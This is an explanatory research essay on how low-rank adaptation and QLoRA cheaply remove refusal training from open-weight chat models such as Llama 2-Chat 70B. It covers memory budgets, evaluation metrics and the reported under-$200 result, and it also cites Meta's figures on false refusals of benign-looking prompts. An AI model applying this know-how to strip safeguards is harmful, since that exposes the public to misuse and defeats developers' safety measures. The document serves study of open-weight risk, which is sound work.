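# Removing refusal training from 70-billion-parameter open chat models with low-rank adaptation

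## Refusal training, open weights and low-rank updates

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Refusal training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request to write a scam email. The network stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and change them. Refusal removal means changing them so that the model stops declining harmful requests.

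In an early study, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported spending under $200 to remove nearly all refusals from the model, which Meta had released in July of that year. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction alongside them. Researchers have since run similar experiments on models with half a billion to a trillion parameters, which makes it possible to study how the cost and the result change with model size.

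### How Meta taught Llama 2-Chat to refuse

Meta first trained the base model, Llama 2, on 2 trillion tokens of public text. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say they chose not to filter toxic material out of this text, partly because they expected the model to need fewer safety examples later. Llama 2-Chat's refusals therefore come almost entirely from later training, which Meta applied to a model that had already learned from the toxic material.

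That work began with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw an unsafe answer, then wrote a safe answer to each. The prompts covered criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Fine-tuning (continuing to train a finished model on new examples) then shifted the weights to make the written answers more probable. After a few thousand safety examples, the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the annotators did, and Meta stopped collecting examples.

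Meta turned to human preference feedback instead. Annotators wrote prompts and picked the better of two answers to each, or the safer one when the data was for safety training. Meta gathered more than a million such comparisons and used them to train reward models, networks that score the quality of an answer to a prompt. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, since giving users exactly what they asked for can be unsafe. The chat model then wrote answers, the reward models scored them, and further training adjusted the chat model's weights to favour high-scoring answers. The safety score determined the reward for prompts that Meta had tagged as risky and for any answer with a very low safety score, while the helpfulness score determined it in all other cases.

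The last method was context distillation. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt and collected the model's more cautious answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. Some of these answers were vague, so Meta kept an answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original answer.

Touvron and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, while the final version declined and offered to help with something else. They also increased the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000 samples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed. The average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but the model wrongly refused more often. These false refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts,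 at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

Meta released Llama 2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because there had not been enough time for red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. Overall, more than 350 people took part in the red teaming, and they attacked the model by typing prompts. Lermen and colleagues observe that Meta's account does not discuss what happens when someone retrains the model.

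### Why nobody can recall a released model

Llama 2-Chat is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the terms apart because most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data or the training pipeline. Changing the model's behaviour requires neither. Meta used fine-tuning to train the model to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it again on examples they choose. The downloaded file does not separate the weights responsible for refusing from the rest or protect them from changes.

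*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups: removing dangerous knowledge from the model, training it to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and controlling who has access. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can use all four. Publishing the weights gives up access control, and the developer can no longer enforce filters because users run the model on their own machines. The remaining two, knowledge removal and refusal training, are properties of the weights, so fine-tuning can change them.

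Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back, because other people have copies. If the developer corrects a flaw in a new version, only those who choose to install it benefit. The developer cannot see how people use the old version, and a single altered copy can spread to many users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem for these reasons, and adds that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

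There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers often need them to study how networks work internally. Organisations with sensitive records can run an open-weight model without sending data elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one for themselves. The best open-weight models are also strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

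Tse and colleagues argue that the danger of deliberate retraining of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill. How far that holds depends on how much of a large model a person must train.

### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary, or full, fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. A 70B model has 70 billion of these adjustable numbers, and the training software keeps several working values for each. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method, based on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

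Take one weight matrix W. It receives a list of d_in numbers, x, and turns it into a list of d_out numbers, h = Wx. LoRA freezes W, so that training cannot alter it, and adds a second route from x to h:

h = Wx + BAx

The matrix A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them to the full length of the output. The product BA has the same shape as W, so their outputs can be added. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be. A rank-1 correction can push the output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input, while a rank-16 correction can combine 16 directions.

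Training starts with random numbers in A and only zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Each training step adjusts A and B a little and leaves W unchanged.

A holds r × d_in numbers and B holds d_out × r, so the total for one matrix is r(d_in + d_out), the count given in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67.1 million entries. A rank-16 update to it trains 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many. Because the full matrix grows with the product of its sides and the update only with their sum, the percentage falls as models get wider:

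| Size of matrix | Entries in W | Numbers trained at rank 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million | 262,144 | 0.39% |
| 12,288 × 12,288 | 151.0 million | 393,216 | 0.26% |

The bottom row matches the width of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model on which Hu and colleagues ran their largest tests. They trained it to turn English questions into database queries, correcting two types of matrix in each layer. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning, with random variation of about half a point. Even rank 1 was enough for this task, but they did not expect that to be true everywhere, and suggested that teaching a model a language absent from its original training might well need a far higher rank.

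Refusal removal looks more like the easy case than the hard one, because Llama 2-Chat could already write the scam email before its safety training. Another measurement by Hu and colleagues also supports this view. They compared a trained rank-4 correction with the GPT-3 matrix it corrected, and found that it mostly amplified directions that were already present in the matrix but weak, making them about twenty times stronger. But they studied a different task and model, so this result cannot establish what rank refusal removal needs.

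When training ends, the A and B matrices go into a file called an adapter. In one GPT-3 configuration, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. A user can load the adapter alongside an unchanged copy of the model, swap it for another adapter, or permanently add BA to W, after which the model runs at its original speed. Lermen and colleagues compare adapters to software plug-ins. With open-weight models, a person can share a change in behaviour by sending only the adapter to anyone who already has the model.

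Quantization also saves memory, by storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, but it introduces some rounding error. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on top of a frozen, quantized model.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Experiments on refusal removal use one of three measures. The simplest is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". For one of their two test sets, a person also read every answer.

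The attack success rate instead measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of harmful test requests, defines it using a classifier, a second model that returns 1 if an answer does what the request asked and 0 if it does not. The rate is the average of these scores.

A compliance score grades how far an answer fulfils the request. One widely used grader, StrongREJECT, is a language model that decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out, the score is

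(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Under the grader's instructions, printed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), an answer with no specific help counts as a refusal, however willing it sounds.

Different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same reply. Suppose a test request asks for a fake news story about a city banning umbrellas, and the model replies that it cannot write fake news but then adds the headline "Mayor outlaws umbrellas". A phrase search finds "cannot" and records a refusal, so the refusal rate for this one request is 100%. A classifier that looks for a made-up news item records a successful attack, so the attack success rate is also 100%. A StrongREJECT-style grader might mark the reply as a non-refusal, then give it 2 out of 5 for specificity and 1 out of 5 for convincingness. These ratings rescale to 0.25 and 0, which average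 to a compliance score of 0.125.

Evaluators also disagree about real answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under an automated prompt attack and scored them with eight common evaluators. All eight agreed that the attack had failed on 918 answers and succeeded on 10, but they disagreed on the other 112. The attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. Two evaluators ranked the models in opposite orders, though a human reader found little difference between the two models. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds the hard cases among answers that do not refuse, where an evaluator has to decide whether the model actually provided what was requested. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model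 may write can change a success rate based on matching phrases by up to 30%.

The choice of evaluator matters less when refusal removal has a large effect. Wan and colleagues also tested a method that edits the weights directly, and all eight evaluators scored it 58 to 91 points above the prompt attack. An effect that large shows up on any of the measures, but a gap of a few points between a small model and a large one may not, and could come from the evaluator alone. None of the measures checks whether the answers are correct.

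### What size might change

Larger models have wider weight matrices and usually more of them, so an adapter of fixed rank trains a smaller share of the parameters as model size increases. A rank that is ample at 7B might therefore be too low at 70B or 400B. But larger models also tend to learn more from the same data. Touvron and colleagues found that their larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same number of comparisons. If this also holds for refusal removal, larger models could be easier to alter.

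Comparing sizes within a family does not reliably isolate the effect of parameter count, because developers do not always train the sizes alike. Meta had the 70B Llama 2-Chat write several answers to each prompt and trained it on whichever the reward model scored highest. It trained the smaller versions on the 70B model's selected answers instead of their own, and left the effect of this for later study. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, Meta also penalised the 7B and 13B models twice as heavily as the larger ones for drifting from their starting point. The 7B model therefore learned its refusals partly by imitating the 70B model, and they may be easier or harder to remove for reasons unrelated to parameter count.

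The effects of size and training are even harder to separate in the Llama 3 family, because its sizes come from different releases. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five of the models before modifying them. Most complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but the 70B model, from the later Llama 3.3 release, complied far more often than the smaller models or the 405B model. Mazeika and colleagues, who compared 33 models and defences in 2024, found no relation between a model's size and its resistance to attack prompts. But their attacks did not change the weights, so the finding is not evidence of how resistance to retraining changes with size.

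## Fitting a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU: QLoRA in 2023

LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters, but the frozen model must still be held in memory during training. Each GPU, the type of processor used for training, has a fixed amount of memory, and a 65-billion-parameter model at the usual 16 bits per weight takes up 130 GB before training starts. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, May 2023) showed how to fine-tune a model of that size on a single 48 GB GPU, whereas ordinary fine-tuning takes more than 780 GB.

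Dettmers and colleagues developed QLoRA to make fine-tuning affordable for researchers with small budgets. They used it to build chatbots and did not try to remove refusals. They mention misuse only briefly, calling fine-tuning a dual-use technology and arguing that wide access allows more independent study of language models.

### What fills the memory

Full fine-tuning at 16 bits takes 12 bytes of memory per parameter, or 780 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters. The weight itself takes 2 bytes. Its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the model's error, takes another 2. The other 8 hold running averages of past gradients, which are kept by the optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each weight.

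LoRA removes most of this, because the model's weights are frozen and only the adapter's parameters need stored gradients and optimiser state. In the slides for a conference talk on QLoRA, Dettmers and colleagues spread the adapter's memory over all the model's parameters, which gives the budget below. The 8-bit column adds the same adapter memory to 8-bit weights.

| Bits per model parameter | Full, 16-bit | LoRA, 16-bit | LoRA, 8-bit | QLoRA, 4-bit |
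|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradients | 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Optimiser state | 64 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 96 | 17.6 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Total in bytes | 12 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The slides list QLoRA's total as 5.2 bits per parameter, or 46 GB for a 70B model, but the entries add up to 5.6 bits, or 49 GB.

LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for gradients and optimiser states, so the frozen weights account for nearly all of what remains. Quantizing them therefore cuts total memory by a much larger share than it would in full fine-tuning, where the weights are only a sixth of the total.

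Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that each layer computes as text passes through the model, because the software reuses them to calculate the gradients. Their size depends on how much text the model processes at once, so no fixed number of bytes per parameter covers them. Dettmers and colleagues measured this memory for a 7B model reading one text at a time. The gradients of the intermediate results took 567 MB, compared with 26 MB for the adapter and 5,048 MB for the 4-bit model. Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that discards most intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, reduced the 567 MB to 18 MB on average.

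Real training runs therefore need more memory than the budget gives. For a 7B model, the budget gives 84 GB for full fine-tuning and 5 GB for QLoRA. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) reports roughly 80 to 120 GB for full fine-tuning and about 12 GB for QLoRA.

### Which models fit on which cards

In 2023 a good consumer card had 24 GB of memory, a professional card 48 GB and a data-centre card 80 GB. Peddie (2026), in *AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons*, gives 432 GB for AMD's MI455X and 288 GB for Nvidia's Rubin. The table below applies the budget to three model sizes. The figure in brackets is the memory of the smallest card, out of 24, 48, 80 and 432 GB, that holds the total, excluding activations.

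| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16-bit | 84 GB (432) | 156 GB (432) | 840 GB (none) |
| LoRA, 16-bit | 15 GB (24) | 29 GB (48) | 154 GB (432) |
| LoRA, 8-bit | 8 GB (24) | 16 GB (24) | 84 GB (80 with a smaller adapter) |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 5 GB (24) | 9 GB (24) | 49 GB (48 with a smaller adapter) |

Whether the two borderline cases in the last column fit depends on the size of the adapter. The weights of a 70B model take 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 and 35 GB at 4. The slides assume an adapter with about 2.5% as many parameters as the model, which adds 14 GB. A rank-16 adapter on matrices 8,192 wide has about 0.4% as many and adds only about 3 GB, even at the full 12 bytes per trained parameter. The totals then fall to about 73 GB at 8 bits and 38 GB at 4, so both cases fit, with some room left for activations. Lermen and colleagues used the 8-bit option for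 Llama 2-Chat 70B.

A dense model's memory use grows in direct proportion to its number of parameters, even well beyond 70 billion. When engineers at the data company Snowflake fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, switching to LoRA reduced the memory they needed on each GPU from 1.4 TB to 825 GB. The 825 GB works out to 2.04 bytes per parameter, almost all of it for the 16-bit weights. At 4 bits, the weights would take about 203 GB, which fits on either of the new cards.

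Full fine-tuning of a 70B model takes 840 GB, which is still more than any single card holds. Two MI455X cards or three Rubins would just fit it, with 864 GB either way. Large organisations hardly face this limit any more. NVIDIA lists 20.7 TB of GPU memory for a rack of 72 Rubins, which at 12 bytes per parameter is enough to fully fine-tune a 1.7-trillion-parameter model, before activations. QLoRA matters most to people with one or two cards.

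### How QLoRA stores and trains a model

Before QLoRA, researchers could run models in 4-bit form, but the methods they used failed during training. Dettmers and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the 4-bit weights fixed and training only a 16-bit adapter. They also found a more accurate way to round the weights and two further ways to save memory.

Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, so quantization replaces each weight with one of sixteen levels. The software divides each weight in a block of 64 by the largest absolute value in the block and picks the nearest level. It stores the level's number, from 0 to 15, for each weight and keeps one divisor per block (the quantization constant) to undo the scaling later. Small blocks limit the damage from outliers because an unusually large weight squeezes only the other weights in its own block towards zero, where many of them round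 to the same level.

The weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, with many near zero and few at the extremes, so evenly spaced levels would waste some of the sixteen. Dettmers and colleagues spaced the levels so that each should receive about the same number of weights, and called the format 4-bit NormalFloat, or NF4. The levels are about 0.08 apart near zero, while the last two, 0.723 and 1, are 0.277 apart. If the largest weight in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 is divided by 0.08 to give 0.375. The nearest level is 0.338, and multiplying that by 0.08 gives 0.027, which the model uses in place of 0.03 from then on.

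The QLoRA paper compares 4-bit formats by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Across models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, average perplexity was 34.3 with evenly spaced integers, 29.5 with the better of two ordinary floating-point formats, and 27.4 with NF4.

The quantization constants also take up memory. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or more than 4 GB for a 70B model. Double quantization quantizes the constants themselves to 8 bits, using a second, much smaller set of constants. This reduces the overhead from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a 65B model.

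Paged optimisers handle brief peaks in memory use, which occur when a batch contains unusually long texts. They move the optimiser state to the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU runs out of room and bring it back when the next update needs it. Dettmers and colleagues found that a 33B model did not quite fit on a 24 GB card without paging. In their test on 65B models, paging did not slow training, but they did not determine when it would.

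With the pieces in place, a QLoRA layer computes

h = Ŵx + BAx

where Ŵ is the original matrix W after rounding to 4 bits and back. The software expands each matrix to 16 bits just before using it, so the multiplication itself runs at 16 bits and only the storage is at 4.

Training uses these rounded matrices in its calculations but doesn't change them. Suppose an adapter sits in layer 10 of an 80-layer model. To work out how to adjust it, the software starts from the error in the output and works backwards through layers 80 to 11, multiplying by each layer's frozen matrices. It needs the values of those matrices, which it can restore from 4 bits, but it doesn't need a gradient for them. Such a gradient would be of little use anyway, because a weight with only sixteen possible values can't change by the tiny amounts that training requires. The adapter's numbers stay at 16 bits so that they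 can change by such small amounts.

The adapter can also learn to offset some of the rounding error. It trains alongside the rounded model, so any error that hurts the answers in the training examples shows up in the gradients.

In these experiments, LoRA on a 7B model matched full fine-tuning when the adapter covered every type of matrix in each layer, but fell short when it covered only two. When it covered them all, ranks from 8 to 256 gave the same performance. Dettmers and colleagues did this comparison only at 7B.

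### The same training at 4 and 16 bits

To see how much rounding lowers accuracy, Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters for the original LLaMA models at four sizes, once on 16-bit weights and once on 4-bit. They trained on two public collections of instructions and answers, Alpaca and FLAN v2, and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

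| Model | Alpaca, 16-bit | Alpaca, 4-bit | FLAN v2, 16-bit | FLAN v2, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 38.4 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 44.5 |
| 13B | 47.2 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| 33B | 57.7 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| 65B | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 63.9 |

The averages are 53.0 at 16 bits and 53.1 at 4 bits. Relative to the 16-bit version, the 4-bit version did worst at 33B and best at 65B, so the effect of rounding shows no trend with model size. Gaps of about a point probably mean little. In *AQLoRA* (2026), a later comparison on small models, one quantized method scored 1.1 points higher than QLoRA in a single run, but only 0.3 points higher when averaged over three. In the repeated runs, QLoRA averaged 74.69 and 16-bit LoRA averaged 74.80.

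The exam is a weaker test for large models. Fine-tuning on FLAN v2 raised the 7B model's score from 35.1 to 44.5, so the 4-bit adapter had clearly learned something. It raised the 65B model's score only from 63.4 to 63.9, and Alpaca lowered it. At that size, the comparison mostly shows that rounding did not damage what the model already knew. It does not settle whether a 4-bit adapter can teach a large model a new behaviour as well as a 16-bit one can, which is closer to what refusal removal requires.

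Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco. They trained the 65B version in 24 hours on one GPU. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 test prompts and gave them 99.3% of the score it gave ChatGPT's, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. This is some evidence that QLoRA can match 16-bit finetuning, but they didn't train a 16-bit Guanaco for comparison.

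Dettmers and colleagues compared the large models only with 16-bit LoRA. They write in the abstract that QLoRA preserves full 16-bit fine-tuning performance, but they acknowledge near the end of the paper that they did not establish this at 33B and 65B, because full fine-tuning at those sizes would have taken too many resources. Their evidence on full fine-tuning comes from smaller models, chiefly Google's T5 family. On a test of following written instructions, the 3B T5 model scored 54.3 with full fine-tuning in earlier published work, 54.9 when they repeated it, and 55.3 with QLoRA. At 11B, the published score was 62.0, compared with 60.9 for QLoRA and 60.7 for 16-bit LoRA. If the shortfall at 11B is real, it comes from training an adapter instead of the whole model, not from rounding the weights.

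Finer measures do show some loss in quality. *QuAILoRA* (2024) compared the perplexity of 4-bit and 8-bit QLoRA models after fine-tuning and found that the 4-bit models predicted text slightly worse. Choosing better starting values for the adapter recovered about three quarters of the difference without using more memory. The losses become large below 4 bits. In *LowRA* (2025), reducing the frozen model from 4 to 2.25 bits raised perplexity by about 2.5 points for both Llama 2 7B (from 6.22 to 8.67) and the 13B version (from 4.79 to 7.31).

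### Whether rounding matters less in larger models

Engineers who quantize very large models for everyday use tend to think that larger models tolerate quantization better. Nvidia's *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) calls this an empirical finding and gives two examples, both rounded to a 4-bit format with no training afterwards. A 253B model derived from Llama went from 96.6% to 96.2% on a mathematics test and from 75.7% to 74.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, went from 95.4% to 94.2% and from 69.7% to 69.2% on the same tests, though it started as an 8-bit model. These small losses extend the evidence to models ten times the size of the largest LLaMA, but establishing a trend would also require results from small models quantized the same way.

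Training history also seems to affect quantization error. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked this error during the training of open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They found that the error depended on the learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training) and other training choices, and was largely independent of the amount of training text. Two models of equal size can therefore respond differently to the same rounding. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), which covers models trained with 4-bit rounding from the start, gives a formula that predicts the error from model size, the amount of training text and the number of weights that share a constant.

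In at least one study, the largest model lost the most accuracy after quantization. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 8-bit versions of three models on Bangla. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B kept nearly all their accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57.4%. This is weak evidence against a benefit from size, because the 20B model was quantized with a different method, possibly tuned on English text alone, and is a mixture-of-experts model, while the other two are dense.

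A fixed amount of memory can hold a small model at high precision or a large one at low precision. A card with 35 GB available for weights can hold 17.5 billion parameters at 16 bits or 70 billion at 4. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for a given total number of bits, 4-bit models were the most accurate on altered inputs, mainly because the lower precision leaves room for a larger model. The larger models were also worse at signalling which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but this was true at 16 bits as well, so rounding does not explain it.

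The results suggest that 4-bit rounding degrades a 70B or 400B model no more than it degrades a 7B one, and perhaps less. They do not support the same conclusion for 2 or 3 bits.

### Refusals at 4 and 8 bits

These experiments measured general ability, through tests such as exams and text prediction, but not refusals, which could be more or less sensitive to rounding than knowledge of history or mathematics.

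The nearest thing to a direct test is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, who fine-tuned two 7B chat models with QLoRA at 8 and at 4 bits. They were studying how quantization weakens safeguards and how to repair them. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0.3% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and 9.2% for Google's Gemma 7B. Afterwards it depended far more on the training examples than on the number of bits:

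| Model | Training examples | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Harmless | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Indirectly harmful | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Directly harmful | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemma 7B | Harmless | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Indirectly harmful | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Directly harmful | 58.9% | 61.3% |

The 4-bit rate is higher in every row, by 0.6 to 6.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower precision weakens safeguards further. Rounding to 4 bits therefore did not hinder refusal removal at 7B. But the table has no 16-bit column, so we can't tell from it whether fine-tuning at full precision would have done better or worse than either.

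Rounding can also change refusals without fine-tuning, so small gaps like these are hard to interpret. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared the original and quantized versions of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two test settings. In one setting, 4-bit rounding raised Qwen 2.5 3B's share of harmful answers from 18.0% to 24.2%. In the other, it lowered Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with harmful requests from 45.0% to 34.8%. The third model showed no significant change in either setting, and 8-bit rounding did not significantly change the rate for any of the three.

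Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. Individual sets of random errors moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. The two original shifts therefore came from the rounding method's particular errors, and a different 4-bit format left both models' rates unchanged. Such errors could also explain a gap of 2 or even 7 points between Chen and colleagues' 8-bit and 4-bit models, even if the fine-tuning worked equally well in both.

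Neither study includes a chat model larger than 7B. At 7B, precision has a much smaller effect than fine-tuning, which raised Llama 2-Chat's attack success rate on directly harmful examples by more than 80 percentage points at both 8 and 4 bits.

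## Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023: refusals removed for under $200

In October 2023, two research groups showed that fine-tuning removes refusals from the smaller Llama 2-Chat models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7B model in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, and Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7B and 13B models in *Shadow Alignment*. Neither group attempted the 70B model. Yang and colleagues left it out because of hardware limits. Training every weight of a 70B model, as they did with the smaller ones, takes about 840 GB of memory, and their eight 80 GB GPUs had 640 GB in total.

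Later that month, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove refusals from the 70B model. Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and in October 2023 the ten highest-ranked public models on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, were all derived from it.

### One rented GPU and a $200 ceiling

Lermen and colleagues, who worked with Palisade Research, applied the same approach to all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. For the 70B model, they stored the frozen weights at 8 bits, which reduced the memory needed for training to between 70 and 80 GB, and trained a LoRA adapter on a single GPU. They spent less than $200 per model on GPU rental and synthetic data (training text written by a language model).

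The $200 figure is an upper limit and does not show what each model size cost. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the 13B model, prices GPU time at $1.50 an hour, so $200 would buy 133 hours. The work probably took less time, since *Badllama 3* (2024) puts refusal removal in 2023 at tens of GPU hours, before newer methods cut it to minutes. Using the same hourly price, *BadLlama* estimates that Meta spent about $553,000 on computing to train the 13B model, and removing its refusals cost less than 0.04% of that.

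Lermen and colleagues did not release the modified weights, the training data or the exact method. They argued that the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to make their point, and that further detail would mainly help people copy the work for harmful ends. They thought a leak of their own models would pose little danger, partly because other developers had already released unrestricted versions of Llama 2. Most of those developers had started from the base model, which never went through refusal training. The other developers' models still refused slightly more often than the ones Lermen and colleagues made.

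As a result, nobody outside the group can rerun the training or regrade the answers. The withheld details include the adapter's rank and the amount of training data, which are among the most useful numbers for estimating how the effort grows with model size. Outsiders also cannot check how closely the training examples resembled the test requests, and a close resemblance would inflate the results.

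Other researchers have to check the result by running similar experiments of their own, and several have. Volkov, who extended the work to Llama 3 in 2024, aimed to use standard benchmarks and release evaluations that others could reproduce. The original paper has been influential despite its gaps. Lermen and colleagues presented it as a talk at a 2024 workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and other papers had cited it 173 times by September 2026.

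### What the modified 70B model still refused

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in July 2023 to test attack prompts. The original 70B model refused nearly all of them, while the modified model refused 5 (1.0%).

Lermen and colleagues also wrote a test set, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories: hate speech, harassment, homicide, misinformation, hacking, weapons and other illegal activity. The original 70B model refused 744 of them (95.0%) and the modified model refused 5 (0.6%).

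A larger version of RefusalBench adds 103 requests that involve copyright, for a total of 886. The modified model refused 1.9% of these, or 17 requests. If 5 of those refusals fall in the original seven categories, the model refused 12 of the 103 copyright requests, or about 12%, which is about eighteen times its rate on the other requests. The training examples may not have covered copyright, but only someone with the data could confirm this. Gade and colleagues found a similar exception in their 13B model, which followed 99.5% of requests in most categories but only 90% of those for hate speech. A model can therefore have an overall refusal rate near zero and still refuse many requests on one topic.

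With so few refusals, the estimated refusal rates are also uncertain. If the requests were independent, 5 refusals in 520 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.2%, and 5 in 783 with a rate of about 0.2% to 1.5%.

On AdvBench, the original models refused almost every request at all three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B), while the modified versions refused almost none. For a tougher comparison, Lermen and colleagues repeated the test with a simple prompt trick that makes Llama 2-Chat more likely to comply. With the trick, the original models still refused 30% to 50% of the requests, while the modified models refused none at any size. The team ran RefusalBench only on the 70B model.

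The modified 70B model kept its general ability, at least as measured by two tests. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on the MMLU exam and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. These gains are too small to mean much, but the scores rule out serious damage to the abilities these tests measure.

Both tests are multiple choice, however, and a model could keep its knowledge while getting worse at writing. Qi and colleagues saw some sign of this in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. After training on 100 harmful examples, its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46. I would not expect a similar loss to show up in MMLU scores.

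### Two counts for the same model: 618 and 744

The refusal count for the original 70B model is less certain than the count for the modified one. In the first version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues reported that the original refused 618 of the 783 RefusalBench requests, or 78.9%. The later version gives 744, or 95.0%, for the same model and requests. The modified model's count barely changed between versions. In the first, a search for stock phrases found 3 refusals and a person who read all 783 answers counted 4, while the later version gives 5.

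The phrase search is a likely source of the discrepancy. It misses any refusal that uses none of the listed phrases, so it can miss many when a model refuses hundreds of times. A capitalization error may also have contributed. The first version's appendix describes searching lower-case text for eleven phrases, but it prints four of them with capital letters. If the code used the phrases as printed, those four could never have matched.

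Human evaluation supports the higher count. Gade and colleagues hired three people, who judged answers to the same 783 requests without knowing which model had written them. The judges disagreed on only 3% of cases and found that the original 13B model refused almost all requests in every category. Meta trained the 70B model to refuse in much the same way.

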